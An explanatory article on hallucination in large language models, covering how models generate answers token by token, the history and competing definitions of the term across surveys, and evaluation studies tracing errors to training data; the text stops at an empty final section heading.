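# What hallucination means in large language models, and why models state falsehoods when they answer questions

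## How a language model answers a question

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and then train further to answer users. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain false or unsupported statements, worded as plainly as the true ones. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. The word is now standard in computer science and the press, but researchers disagree on what it covers, so an answer that is a hallucination under one definition can be a correct reply under another.

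The Norwegian author Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (Nobel Prize, 2023). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical failure with a model that is asked "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The model names Haruki Murakami and adds that he won for "masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". Murakami is a real novelist and his novels do explore those themes, so only the prize is invented. A model produces right and wrong answers by the same procedure.

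### From prompt to answer

The model receives the user's question as part of a longer text, called the context. The developer usually puts a system prompt before the question, a standing instruction that the user does not see. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model to "answer concisely and correctly". The context also includes earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents.

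Software then splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Each token has an index number that points to an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the token in later calculations.

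The embeddings pass through the layers of a neural network, which performs a long series of calculations using weights, constants that were fixed during training. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program then picks one token. It may take the most probable one, or it may draw one at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw picks less probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again. Once "all" has been added, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

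In symbols, if q is the context and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens of an answer, the model gives that answer the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already chosen, so the first token strongly affects the answer to the Nobel question. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Jon" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Haruki" has 0.2. A program that always takes the most probable token will begin with "Jon", but one that draws in proportion to the probabilities will begin with "Haruki" one time in five. "Murakami" is then nearly certain to follow, and a phrase about alienation or surrealism becomes likely after it, because text about Murakami often mentions them. If the model had different weights, "Haruki" might be the most probable first token, and a program that always takes the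 most probable token would then give the wrong answer every time.

### Why no step checks the answer

No step in this loop checks the Nobel records. The instruction to answer correctly adds a few more tokens to the context, which can change the probabilities but does not give the model a way to look anything up. Facts can affect the answer only through the weights, if the training text contained them, or through the context, if someone has put them there.

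The first route works surprisingly well because the correct answer to a question is very often its likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The training text contains many lists of questions with answers, and many pages about Darwin, so "Charles" is a probable token after the question and "Darwin" is a probable one after "Charles".

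Still, a token's probability measures how likely that wording is to come next, not how likely the claim is to be true. In the Darwin example, "The" could begin an equally correct sentence, which lowers the probability of "Charles". A modest probability for "Jon" might likewise mean that the model also gives some probability to another winner, or only that the answer could begin in several ways.

Developers now train many models to write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. In that reasoning, a model can review a draft answer and catch mistakes, but it does so with the same loop and the same weights that produced the draft. Although the procedure has no separate checking step, the network's calculations may still carry some signal of what is true, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

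### What training puts into the model

In pretraining, the model predicts each token in text from the web and books. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model learns whatever patterns help it predict the text, whether or not they are facts. To predict the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it has to learn that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. From sentences that begin "The professor said that he", it can also learn to associate professors with men.

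A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with something other than an answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a useful assistant, addresses this. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, such as a question about the first woman to win a Nobel Prize with the response "Marie Curie; Physics". The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, says that pretraining builds knowledge of the world and instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format.

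Two further kinds of post-training commonly follow. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred one, even though it may contain false statements. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred response falsely states that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the United States, while the rejected response is just "Yes". The other kind of training rewards the model for answers that a program can verify, mostly in mathematics. This tests correctness, but only during training and on problems with known solutions. The model's answer to a user's later question about the Nobel Prize does not go through such a test.

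A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. For example, a model can answer "Paris" when asked where the Louvre is, without consulting a document, because it learned the association in pretraining. Parametric knowledge doesn't include events after the training text ends. If that text ends in the summer of 2023, the weights can hold a lot about the novelists Fosse and Murakami, but not who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that October. Jurafsky and Martin report that models sometimes answer wrongly even when their weights hold the right fact, apparently because the network fails to recall it.

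### With the book closed, with the book open, or not at all

Closed-book question answering means answering from parametric knowledge alone. The term comes from examinations. Zhong's lecture slides, *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compare the model to a student who has memorised the entire library but may not look at a book during the exam. The Murakami answer is closed-book because Liu and colleagues specify that the model in their example has only parametric knowledge.

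In open-book question answering, the model is given text to draw on in its context, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The basic form has three steps. A search program finds the passages in a collection that best match the question. Software joins those passages to the question in one prompt, with a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". The model then generates an answer in the ordinary way. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a system asked what year *The Magic Flute* premiered can reply "1791" and cite the page it used. For the Nobel question, the search might return the press release, which would make "Jon" a very probable first token even for a model whose training ended before the announcement.

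In the formula above, retrieval only lengthens q. The press release changes the probabilities but not the rest of the loop. It doesn't change the weights either, so the model retains none of the retrieved text after the conversation ends.

Many current systems let the model generate search commands among its other tokens, so its output determines whether a search is run and with what query. In one recorded run, a model was asked which other device can control the program that the Apple Remote was made for. It first searched for the remote and found the program's name, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" returned no exact match, so the model tried "Front Row (software)" from the list of similar titles. It found the answer on that page: the function keys of a keyboard.

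A model may also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, give the example of a model that is asked for the most popular task in language research in 2022. It apologises, says that it does not know and suggests a search engine. They count this reply as a fault because it is uninformative, but they distinguish it from hallucination. A model produces an abstention in the same way as any other answer, when "I don't know" is a probable string of tokens. Post-training can make that string more or less probable. In one preference example, the question is what malaria is, the preferred response quotes a public health agency, and the rejected response is "I don't know what malaria is". That preference is sensible for malaria, since any large model has the answer in its weights. Questions with obscure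 answers are harder, and Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture at MIT, link the persistence of hallucination to the incentives that evaluations create.

### How the word changed its meaning

The word "hallucination" entered computing around 2000, in computer vision, where it meant usefully inventing detail, such as adding pixels to sharpen a blurred picture. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this use and a later, unfavourable one, in which a program reports objects that a picture does not contain. Researchers working on text adopted the later sense, drawing on psychology, where a hallucination is a perception that no outside stimulus has caused.

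No single paper introduced the word "hallucination" to work on text. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) cites uses from 2017, 2018 and 2019. The best-known early paper is *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, which later papers usually cite under the name of another of its authors, Katherine Lee. It describes translations "completely untethered from the source material" that were easy to provoke, since a slight change to the input sentence could be enough to ruin the output. Without such changes the failure is uncommon, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes it as much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering.

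In this first sense, a hallucinated translation had almost no connection to the source sentence. Whether the source sentence was true did not matter, so a faithful translation of a false sentence was still a good translation.

Researchers working on summarisation came to apply the word "hallucination" to single details. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a news text reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun but doesn't name a country, and the summary states that China has started such trials. Most of a summary like this may follow the article closely, but researchers counted the added detail as a hallucination because the article does not support it. By the usual definition, the detail would count as a hallucination even if it were true.

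The definition was hard to apply to question answering, because a question on its own comes with no article to compare the answer with. In 2022, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering. They observed that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, so answers were compared with facts instead of an article.

The word "hallucination" spread with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and "hallucinate" was a word of the year in 2023. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for papers that define the term and found hardly any outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release. By October 2023 they had 333 papers with a definition, from medicine, law and education among other fields. Some of these papers reused earlier definitions, but there was no consistent meaning across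 them. Some definitions required text that is irrelevant to its input, some required factual error, and others referred to fiction or nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues write that the definition has "considerably expanded", and that recent research deals mostly with conflict between answers and facts. Teaching material reflects the change. Horokh and Rizzo define a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, and Jurafsky and Martin define it as a response "not faithful to the facts of the world". Read literally, these definitions would count a faithful translation of a false sentence as a hallucination, which it was not in the 2018 usage. Some researchers have since also applied the word to the actions of models that operate software, for instance when an action does not fit what is on the screen.

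### What is the answer being compared with?

People call an answer a hallucination when it conflicts with a source or with the facts of the world. The source may be an article, a sentence to translate or a retrieved page. If the Nobel press release is in the context, the answer "Murakami" conflicts with it. Without a document, there is no source for the answer to conflict with. Judged against the facts of the world, "Murakami" is wrong whatever the context contains.

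Other researchers consider what the model learned. They distinguish between a model whose training text reported Fosse's prize and one whose training text ended before October 2023, although the user sees the same sentence in both cases. Still others consider the model's confidence, and ask whether it stated "Murakami" as fact even though it gave several other names similar probabilities.

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the context contains a forged press release that names Murakami as the winner, the answer "Murakami" agrees with the source but is false. The correct answer, "Fosse", contradicts the source.

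## What the surveys mean by hallucination

Early survey articles defined hallucination by comparing text with a source, and later ones also compared it with the facts. The surveys divide hallucinations into types, but sometimes use the same name for different things.

### Unfaithfulness to a source

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of news summaries, gave the older definition its usual form. The programs in the study reduced each BBC article to a single sentence. The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it was "not supported by the input document". They accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article.

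Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinations by where their content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article being summarised. For example, one article was about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A program's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", wrongly combining a name and an office from the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the article does not contain, such as the first name in another program's "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

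Two years later, Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed the test for them. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the article gives 2019. Extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. The two tests often agree, but they classify two errors in the Goldsmith summaries differently. "Former London mayor" becomes extrinsic under the later test because the article does not mention whether Khan had ever been mayor. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because the article gives the name as Zac. Counts of intrinsic hallucinations from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same test.

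The source depends on the task. For a match report written from statistics, it is the table of scores, and for a chatbot, it is the earlier conversation and any background text. Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the source, which they treat as the opposite of hallucination, and "factuality" to mean agreement with the facts of the world. Some other researchers treat the source itself as the facts, so for them the two words mean the same thing.

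The best argument for this definition is that anyone can check the verdict against a fixed text. Two people who disagree about a summary can look for the relevant line in the article without knowing anything about London politics. The definition also suits tasks in which the reader cares about what the source says. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's record needs to know what is in the record, and an added detail could do harm even if it is true of most patients.

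Faithfulness is also easier than factual truth to check by machine. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether an article implies its summary. The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness and 0.26 with human judgements of factual truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Such a check needs a second measure alongside it, because a summarization program can pass by copying the article's first sentence.

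### True statements that count as hallucinations

Under the older definition, correct information in a summary is a hallucination if the source does not contain it. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example from an article about the migrant crisis. The article refers to "Mr Juncker", and a program's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct and would help a reader who did not know the name, but both are hallucinations because they are not in the article.

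Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles and asked three people to mark the hallucinations in five summaries of each, four by programs and one by the BBC's own journalists. All three agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The figures for the programs ran from 73.1% to 79.3%, and two of the four had a lower rate than the journalists. The journalists' rate was high because each of their "summaries" was really the opening sentence of the article, which often gave facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. The difference between journalists and programs was much larger for intrinsic hallucinations, which appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and between 16.9% and 19.9% of the programs'.

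The two studies seem to differ on how much of the added material is true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of their best program's hallucinations were wrong. Cao and colleagues examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by another program, BART. Of the items that were missing from the article, 441 were true and 421 were not, so about half of the additions were correct.

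Much of the gap may come from what each study judged. In the first study, people judged the whole summary, and one false detail was enough to fail it. By that rule, a summary that correctly supplies the year 2016 still fails if it also names "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, so they would fail only the name. They also counted items as untrue if they could neither confirm nor refute them online, so the share of true items could be higher than half.

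Both groups concluded that true additions can improve a summary. Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on whether to tolerate them, and Ji and colleagues report that in most of the literature researchers treat them with caution because the source cannot confirm them. Ji and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces someone's real email address from its training text, because the address is not in the source. The address is correct, and reproducing it breaches privacy only for that reason.

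### Conflict with the facts

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the older intrinsic and extrinsic types do not fit chat assistants, because assistants handle many kinds of task, users expect them to follow instructions, and most of their hallucinations are factual errors. It replaces those types with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

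Factuality hallucinations include contradictions and fabrications. In a contradiction, a model may name the wrong thing, as when it credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented. It may also state the wrong relation between the right things, as in the survey's example that Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on earlier designs. A fabrication is a claim that nobody can verify. When asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower, a model answers that the work drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, but there is no record of such an animal. The model also claims in the same answer that the tower is widely recognised for starting the global green architecture movement. Huang and colleagues call this an overclaim because no broad consensus supports it.

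Faithfulness hallucinations come in three forms:

- Instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: the user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: the model solves 2x + 3 = 11 by correctly reaching 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3.

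The second form keeps the older definition, with the same odd result that a true statement can count as a hallucination. In another of the survey's examples, a news item mentions a "Dr. Kim", and the model's summary adds that Dr Kim is from South Korea. Huang and colleagues treat the addition as an error because the model inferred the nationality from the name, even though Dr Kim might well be South Korean.

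Huang and colleagues also redefine "extrinsic" in their survey. They call a hallucination extrinsic when neither the source nor external reference works can verify it. Juncker's title was extrinsic in the original sense but is not in the new one, because any reference work would confirm it.

Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into three types, which conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or the facts. In their example of the first type, a user asks for a summary of a text about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas. In the second, the model is answering a question about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and refers first to Adam Silver but later to his predecessor, Stern. In the third, the model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was actually Dulce of Barcelona. The two schemes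 correspond roughly as follows.

| The answer conflicts with | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the user's instruction | instruction inconsistency | input-conflicting |
| a text the user supplied | context inconsistency | input-conflicting |
| the rest of the answer | logical inconsistency | context-conflicting |
| known facts | factual contradiction | fact-conflicting |
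| nothing, because nobody can check it | factual fabrication | fact-conflicting |

"Context" means the supplied material in one scheme and the model's own earlier text in the other. "Conflict" can also include claims that the input does not contradict. Zhang and colleagues gave the model Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor returned to in Japan. The model answered "Eihei-ji". Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of conflict with the input, but the paragraphs contain neither that name nor any other information about which temple it was, so the answer would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' test.

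Zhang and colleagues also list faults they do not count as hallucination. One is vagueness, as in the reply that the capital of France is "the capital of a European country". Another is incompleteness, as in instructions for changing a tyre that stop after two of the four steps.

### The set of valid answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, put the idea into mathematical form. For a question q, let F(q) be the set of all responses that are correct or acceptable. If a model gives the response r, then

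r is a hallucination if and only if r ∉ F(q),

where ∉ means "is not a member of". For the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, F(q) contains "Jon Fosse" and other ways of giving the same answer, and it does not contain "Haruki Murakami". An open question may have a very large set of valid answers. If q includes an article and a request to summarise it, F(q) can consist of the faithful summaries, so one formula covers both of the main definitions.

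The formula does not specify how to decide what belongs in F(q), and most of the disagreement is about that. Under the formula, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless F(q) includes it, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat abstention as a separate fault. Incomplete answers raise the same problem. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he had defeated, and the model gives only the correct date. Li and colleagues count this as a mild faithfulness hallucination, but under Zhang and colleagues' list it would only be incomplete.

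The formula has two further problems. It compares strings of characters, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination if its exact wording is not in the set, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also omits a condition in their verbal definition, which covers only responses that are "seemingly plausible", so a row of random letters counts as a hallucination under the formula but not under the verbal definition.

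For factual questions, Li and colleagues introduce a second set, D, which contains all true statements about the world. A response is a factual hallucination if at least one of its statements is not in D. They classify an invented quotation that no record confirms or refutes as a hallucination. That follows from their definition only if D contains verified statements instead of true ones, because a person may have said something that nobody wrote down. They also count some true responses as hallucinations, when nothing in the training text supports them, which adds a standard based on what the model has learned.

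### Judging an answer claim by claim

Nobody can list every true statement, so researchers choose a reference to stand in for the facts, split the answer into claims, and judge each claim against the reference. Cao and colleagues used a version of this procedure. They looked for each name, date or number in the article, and if the article did not support it, they searched Wikipedia or Google.

Suppose a model answers the Nobel question this way: "The winner was Haruki Murakami, a Japanese novelist who has read Kafka's *The Castle* eleven times." The answer contains three claims, and the verdict on each depends on the reference used to check it. Suppose the encyclopedia has an ordinary entry on Murakami and a list of prizewinners, and the press release names only Fosse.

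| Claim | Judged by an encyclopedia | Judged by the Nobel press release |
|---|---|---|
| Murakami is a Japanese novelist | supported | not mentioned |
| Murakami won the 2023 prize | contradicted | contradicted |
| Murakami has read *The Castle* eleven times | not mentioned | not mentioned |

If only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, the rate is one in three with either reference. If unsupported claims also count, the rate is two in three with the encyclopedia and three in three with the press release. A researcher who judges whole answers would record one hallucinated answer out of one. The rate also depends on how the answer is split. If "Japanese" and "novelist" were separate claims, the lowest rate would be one in four. A published hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless these choices are reported with it.

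Splitting a response into separate statements also hides some errors. In another example from Li and colleagues, a response is introduced as a description of Biden's record in office but attributes to him a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term. To find that contradiction, a judge has to compare the statements with one another as well as with a reference. The equation that ends in x = 3 requires the same comparisons.

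Even with a reference, people may judge differently. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) reports on a competition to build hallucination detectors, and concludes from its data that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people disagree about what counts. The best detectors misclassified one item in six, and on the ambiguous items the results were compatible with random guessing. Cao and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They were judging single names, dates and numbers by a fixed procedure, which leaves less room for opinion than judging a whole sentence.

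### Claims that are hard to judge

The procedure works well for the winner of a prize, but less well when reference works disagree. Huang and colleagues mark "Edison invented the light bulb" as false because he improved on earlier designs, but elsewhere in the same survey they object only that he was not the sole inventor. The verdict depends on what "invented" requires, and an encyclopedia that credits Edison would support the claim. One way to avoid this problem is to judge a claim about opinion instead. The passage in the survey's Nile example describes the river as "traditionally considered the longest river in the world", which can be true even if another river is longer. If a model drops "traditionally considered" and calls the Nile the longest river, the judge has to decide whether it is.

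Other claims can be true at one time and false at another. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model asked who will be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. The model answered that Michelle Obama had announced her candidacy, which was never true. "Joe Biden" would have been a reasonable answer until he withdrew on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Kamala Harris. A judge would accept that answer using a reference from June but reject it using one from September. The question, the claim and the reference all need dates, because an answer that was right when the user asked may be wrong by the time someone checks it.

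Fiction needs a different reference. If a user asks how a published novel ends, the judge should check the answer against the novel. A claim about a fictional character can still be true or false of the book. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that invents an ending for a novel missing from its training text. If the user asks for a new story, no reference exists until the model writes one. Maynez and colleagues observe that such open-ended writing requires a model to hallucinate, in the sense of adding content that no source supports. In Li and colleagues' terms, F(q) would then include every acceptable story, and a response would fall outside it only if it ignored the request or contradicted itself.

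The surveys differ most over claims that nobody can check. Zhang and colleagues count all of them as fact-conflicting hallucinations, because they want a clear rule. They acknowledge that many researchers disagree, and give the example of a research idea, which may be sensible even though nobody can verify it yet. Such an idea does not clearly conflict with any fact. The line between uncheckable and false is also unclear. Huang and colleagues classify the claim about the Parisian tiger as unverifiable, but most zoologists would call it false, because a tiger living in Paris would have left some trace.

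A third verdict, "unknown", seems the most accurate way to record uncheckable claims, because it would keep them separate from false ones. To calculate a single hallucination rate, however, the researcher must still decide whether unknown claims count towards it.

### Whether usage has settled

Maleki and colleagues found that definitions of hallucination varied, even within a single field. In translation, one definition described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, and another as fluent but inadequate. Most of the 333 papers they collected came from outside the fields where the term first became common. Academic life and education accounted for 88 papers and health for 82, but summarisation for only 19 and translation for 4. They used ChatGPT to summarise the definitions in each field, so those summaries are weaker evidence than the list of definitions itself.

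They also collected proposed replacements for the word, including "confabulation", "delusion", "fabrication" and "stochastic parroting", which means repeating patterns from training data without understanding. But papers defined "fabrication" differently or not at all, and "confabulation" and "delusion" are psychiatric terms, which some critics of "hallucination" had wanted to avoid.

In 2024, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers and surveyed 171 practitioners. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that about 40% of the practitioners preferred the word "fabrication", and that the share of the audited papers that define hallucination had fallen steadily since 2021. Later audits suggest that this decline is not a sign that researchers now take a shared meaning for granted.

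Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged whether a program's output contained hallucinations. The definitions differed in what the judges compared the output with, whether a claim had to be contradicted or merely unverifiable, and how many types of error they recognised. In most evaluations, the judges compared the output with the source text. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and in eleven it was unclear what the judges had used. The definitions were generally vague about whether unverifiable claims counted. Five papers gave no definition, and one told its judges to give a score of 0 for "no stuff that is not factual".

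The small number of factual checks is surprising, since Zhang and colleagues observe that recent research deals mainly with answers that conflict with facts. The number is small partly because nearly half of the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues examined were of summaries, for which the obvious standard is the article being summarized. Question answering had the most varied standards of any task in their audit.

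The newest audit, by Kim and colleagues, covers 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and it also found no consensus. The recent surveys have moved closer together. Those led by Huang, Zhang and Li all separate factual error from failure to follow the user's material, and all have a category for self-contradiction. But their categories don't specify how confidently a model must state an error, and only 35% of the audited papers define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also questioned a small group of 24 first authors from these papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 of the 24 reported having done so in their own work.

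## Hallucination judged by what the model has learned

The surveys compare an answer with a source or with the facts. A model may repeat an outdated statement from its training text or make something up, and neither comparison distinguishes the two because both answers are false. Some researchers count only made-up answers as hallucination. Others count both but also ask whether the model could have given the right answer, since that affects how a developer can correct the error.

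### Training data as the standard

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that researchers should distinguish hallucination from factuality. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its context. One of their examples is a model whose training text ends in September 2023. A user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was false, because Paris had hosted the Games. The answer still agrees with the training text, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks for the location according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document, so they count it as a hallucination.

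Ji also led the 2022 survey that sorted hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *HalluLens* keeps both terms but redefines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data and that the context neither supports nor refutes. For example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes the shop's collections of novels.

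The main argument for this definition is that the two problems need different remedies. Retrieval can supply the newer information needed to correct the Tokyo answer. For the Storyhouse question, the remedy is for the model to abstain, which doesn't let it state anything new. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction in its experiments.

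Outsiders rarely know what a model's training text contains, so Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. For each evaluation, they have a language model write 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, so that developers cannot train on the test in advance. They tested 13 models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions and got 45% of its attempts wrong, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-4o therefore answered about 43 wrong and 53 right, while Llama answered about 12 wrong and 32 right.

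In practice this test compares answers with Wikipedia, as a test of factuality would, and it is stricter than the definition. Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it, and text from the web supports many false claims. A model that repeats a mistake it learned from a fan site would fail the test without hallucinating in their sense.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist. They made 8,000 names, such as the animal name "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from the names of real species and medicines, and added 1,950 names of invented businesses, events and products. No training text describes these things, so any description is a hallucination. Llama 3.1 405B treated them as real in 7% of cases, GPT-4o in 42%, and the small model Mistral 7B in 86%.

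### Tracing errors to the training text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, use training data to explain hallucinations, not to define them. They count any claim that conflicts with established knowledge or with the supplied context, and then sort the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training text, or the model took a fact out of context.
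- Type C: neither the correct nor an incorrect fact was there, and the model over-generalised.

An error can belong to both A and B. For example, a model that states that Barack Obama was born in Kenya may have been trained on both conspiracy sites that make this claim and news reports that correctly give his birthplace as Hawaii.

The mix of types depends on the subject. When Ravichander and colleagues asked models to write Python programs, some programs tried to load packages that were missing from the official index. Of the 29 missing package names from Llama 3 70B, 21 appeared in C4, a large public collection of web text, which suggests Type B errors. Some missing names may not be errors. For example, Llama 2 used "rest_framework", which is the correct name for loading a package that the index lists as "djangorestframework".

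By contrast, when models named the wrong college for a US senator, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the right one, which makes the error Type A. The researchers also asked models about 1,500 meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Three models described many such meetings, but the two names rarely appeared together in any document, so the models were probably not repeating a false report.

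This tracing is approximate. Only OLMo, among the traced models, had published training data, so for the others Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that may overlap with the actual training data. A search for matching words can miss a fact that a text only implies. Finding a claim in the training data also does not prove that the model's answer came from there.

### Popular falsehoods

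The two approaches disagree most about Type B errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for them. One of its questions is who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". People often attribute the remark to Sigmund Freud, but there is no solid evidence that he made it, and the test's correct answer is that nobody knows. A model that answers "Freud" has accurately learned a popular attribution, as pretraining is designed to make it do, and has not invented anything. A larger model may therefore only learn the misconception better, and *TruthfulQA* concluded that larger models were unlikely to solve the problem.

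The Freud answer is a Type B hallucination for Ravichander and colleagues, but a factual error and not a hallucination for Bang and colleagues, who object to the common use of *TruthfulQA* as a hallucination test. They also question its scoring. When they reviewed the results of Llama 3.1 405B, they found more than 200 answers, about a quarter of the test, that had been marked wrong but could have been correct.

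The Freud answer misleads a user who believes it, whether or not it is called a hallucination. Developers have a better reason to separate such errors from hallucinations, because training a model to abstain when it lacks information will not remove a falsehood that it learned well. But it is hard to limit which learned falsehoods are exempt from the label. If support from any part of the training data is enough, a model that repeats the conspiracy sites' claim about Obama's birthplace is not hallucinating either.

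### Errors made despite knowledge

A model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training text, so researchers have to question the model to find out what it can state. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) did this in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* to tell apart errors made out of ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. They asked each question six times in a neutral prompt. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the answer, and if none was, they counted it as ignorant. They left out questions with one to five right answers. They then used a different prompt to ask again the questions whose answers the model knew, and classed any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

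They tried four such prompts. The mildest was a request for factual and precise answers. The harshest began with three other questions and wrong answers to them, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, and the prompt with wrong answers caused the most errors. Even the mildest prompt caused some errors. Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when given the neutral prompt, but in the Pacific when given the mildest one.

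Simhi and colleagues also tried adding a line that asked for factual answers regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but no more than about 3% of the errors it made because it didn't know. The comparison favours the first group, which contains only questions that the model had already answered correctly six times. It still supports the view that rewording a prompt can help only if the model has learned the answer.

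### Measuring how much the answers vary

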